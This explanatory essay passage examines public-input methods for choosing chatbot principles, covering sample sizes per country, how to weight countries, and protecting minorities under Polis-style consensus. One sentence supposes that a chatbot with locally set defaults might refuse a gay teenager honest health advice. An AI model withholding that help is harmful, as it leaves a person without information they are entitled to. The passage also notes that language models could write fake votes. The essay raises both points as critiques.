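Nobody had much reason to attack the experiment, because its model was never going to be a product. If a public vote controlled the political behaviour of a leading chatbot, parties and governments would have a strong motive to manipulate it, and they could use language models to write plausible answers for fake participants. A language model would easily pass the filter that Huang and colleagues used, which was two multiple-choice questions about what people had read and discussed.

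Organisers can also steer a result without faking anything, by choosing the prompts, the seeds and the cut-off. Publishing the votes helps outsiders detect this. It would help more if organisers also published their selection rule before voting began, so that they couldn't adjust it after seeing the results.

### National samples and global products

Americans chose the principles in Collective Constitutional AI, but people around the world use Claude. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other publics might choose different principles.

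Adding countries without adding participants leaves fewer people in each country's sample. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 in each of the other 18 countries. Even a random sample of 37 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The Global Dialogues have around 14 people per country in each round, so they provide some information about a broad international group but very little about a single country such as Kenya. Meta's AI poll had about 380 people per country and a margin of error of about 5 points, but it covered only four countries. OpenAI also required participants to read English, which excludes most people in many of the places where it has users.

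There is no neutral way to combine answers from different countries. Counting every person equally would give India far more influence than Norway, counting every country equally would give each Norwegian far more influence than each Indian, and counting users would favour places where people can afford the product. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* suggests that a system that affects only some people should follow those people's wishes. OpenAI raises the possibility of several default settings for different value systems.

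Setting a chatbot's defaults by local opinion would suit questions of manners, such as how formal it should be. This approach is more dangerous where a national majority wants to restrict a minority. In a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality, such a chatbot might refuse to give a gay teenager honest health advice.

### Minority rights

Polis's consensus score can protect minorities from rules they oppose, but it lets one opinion group block a rule that another group needs. A small minority may not form its own opinion group. A community making up 1% of the population would have about ten members in a sample of 1,002, and they would probably be spread across both groups.

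Choosing the most popular criteria has a similar effect. Hitzig and colleagues say their shorter dataset often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants, and publish the full dataset so that others can see what the shorter one leaves out.

Constitutional democracies put some rights beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. AI companies do something comparable. The Model Spec, for example, has top-level rules that neither users nor developers can override, but a company decides which protections those rules include. A public process could help with that decision if organisers recruited more people from the groups that a rule would affect, reported their votes separately, and let them object before the rule took effect.

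For privacy and ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues did not break down their results by demographic group, so their analysis can't show whether people with disabilities supported the principle that Anthropic adopted on their behalf.
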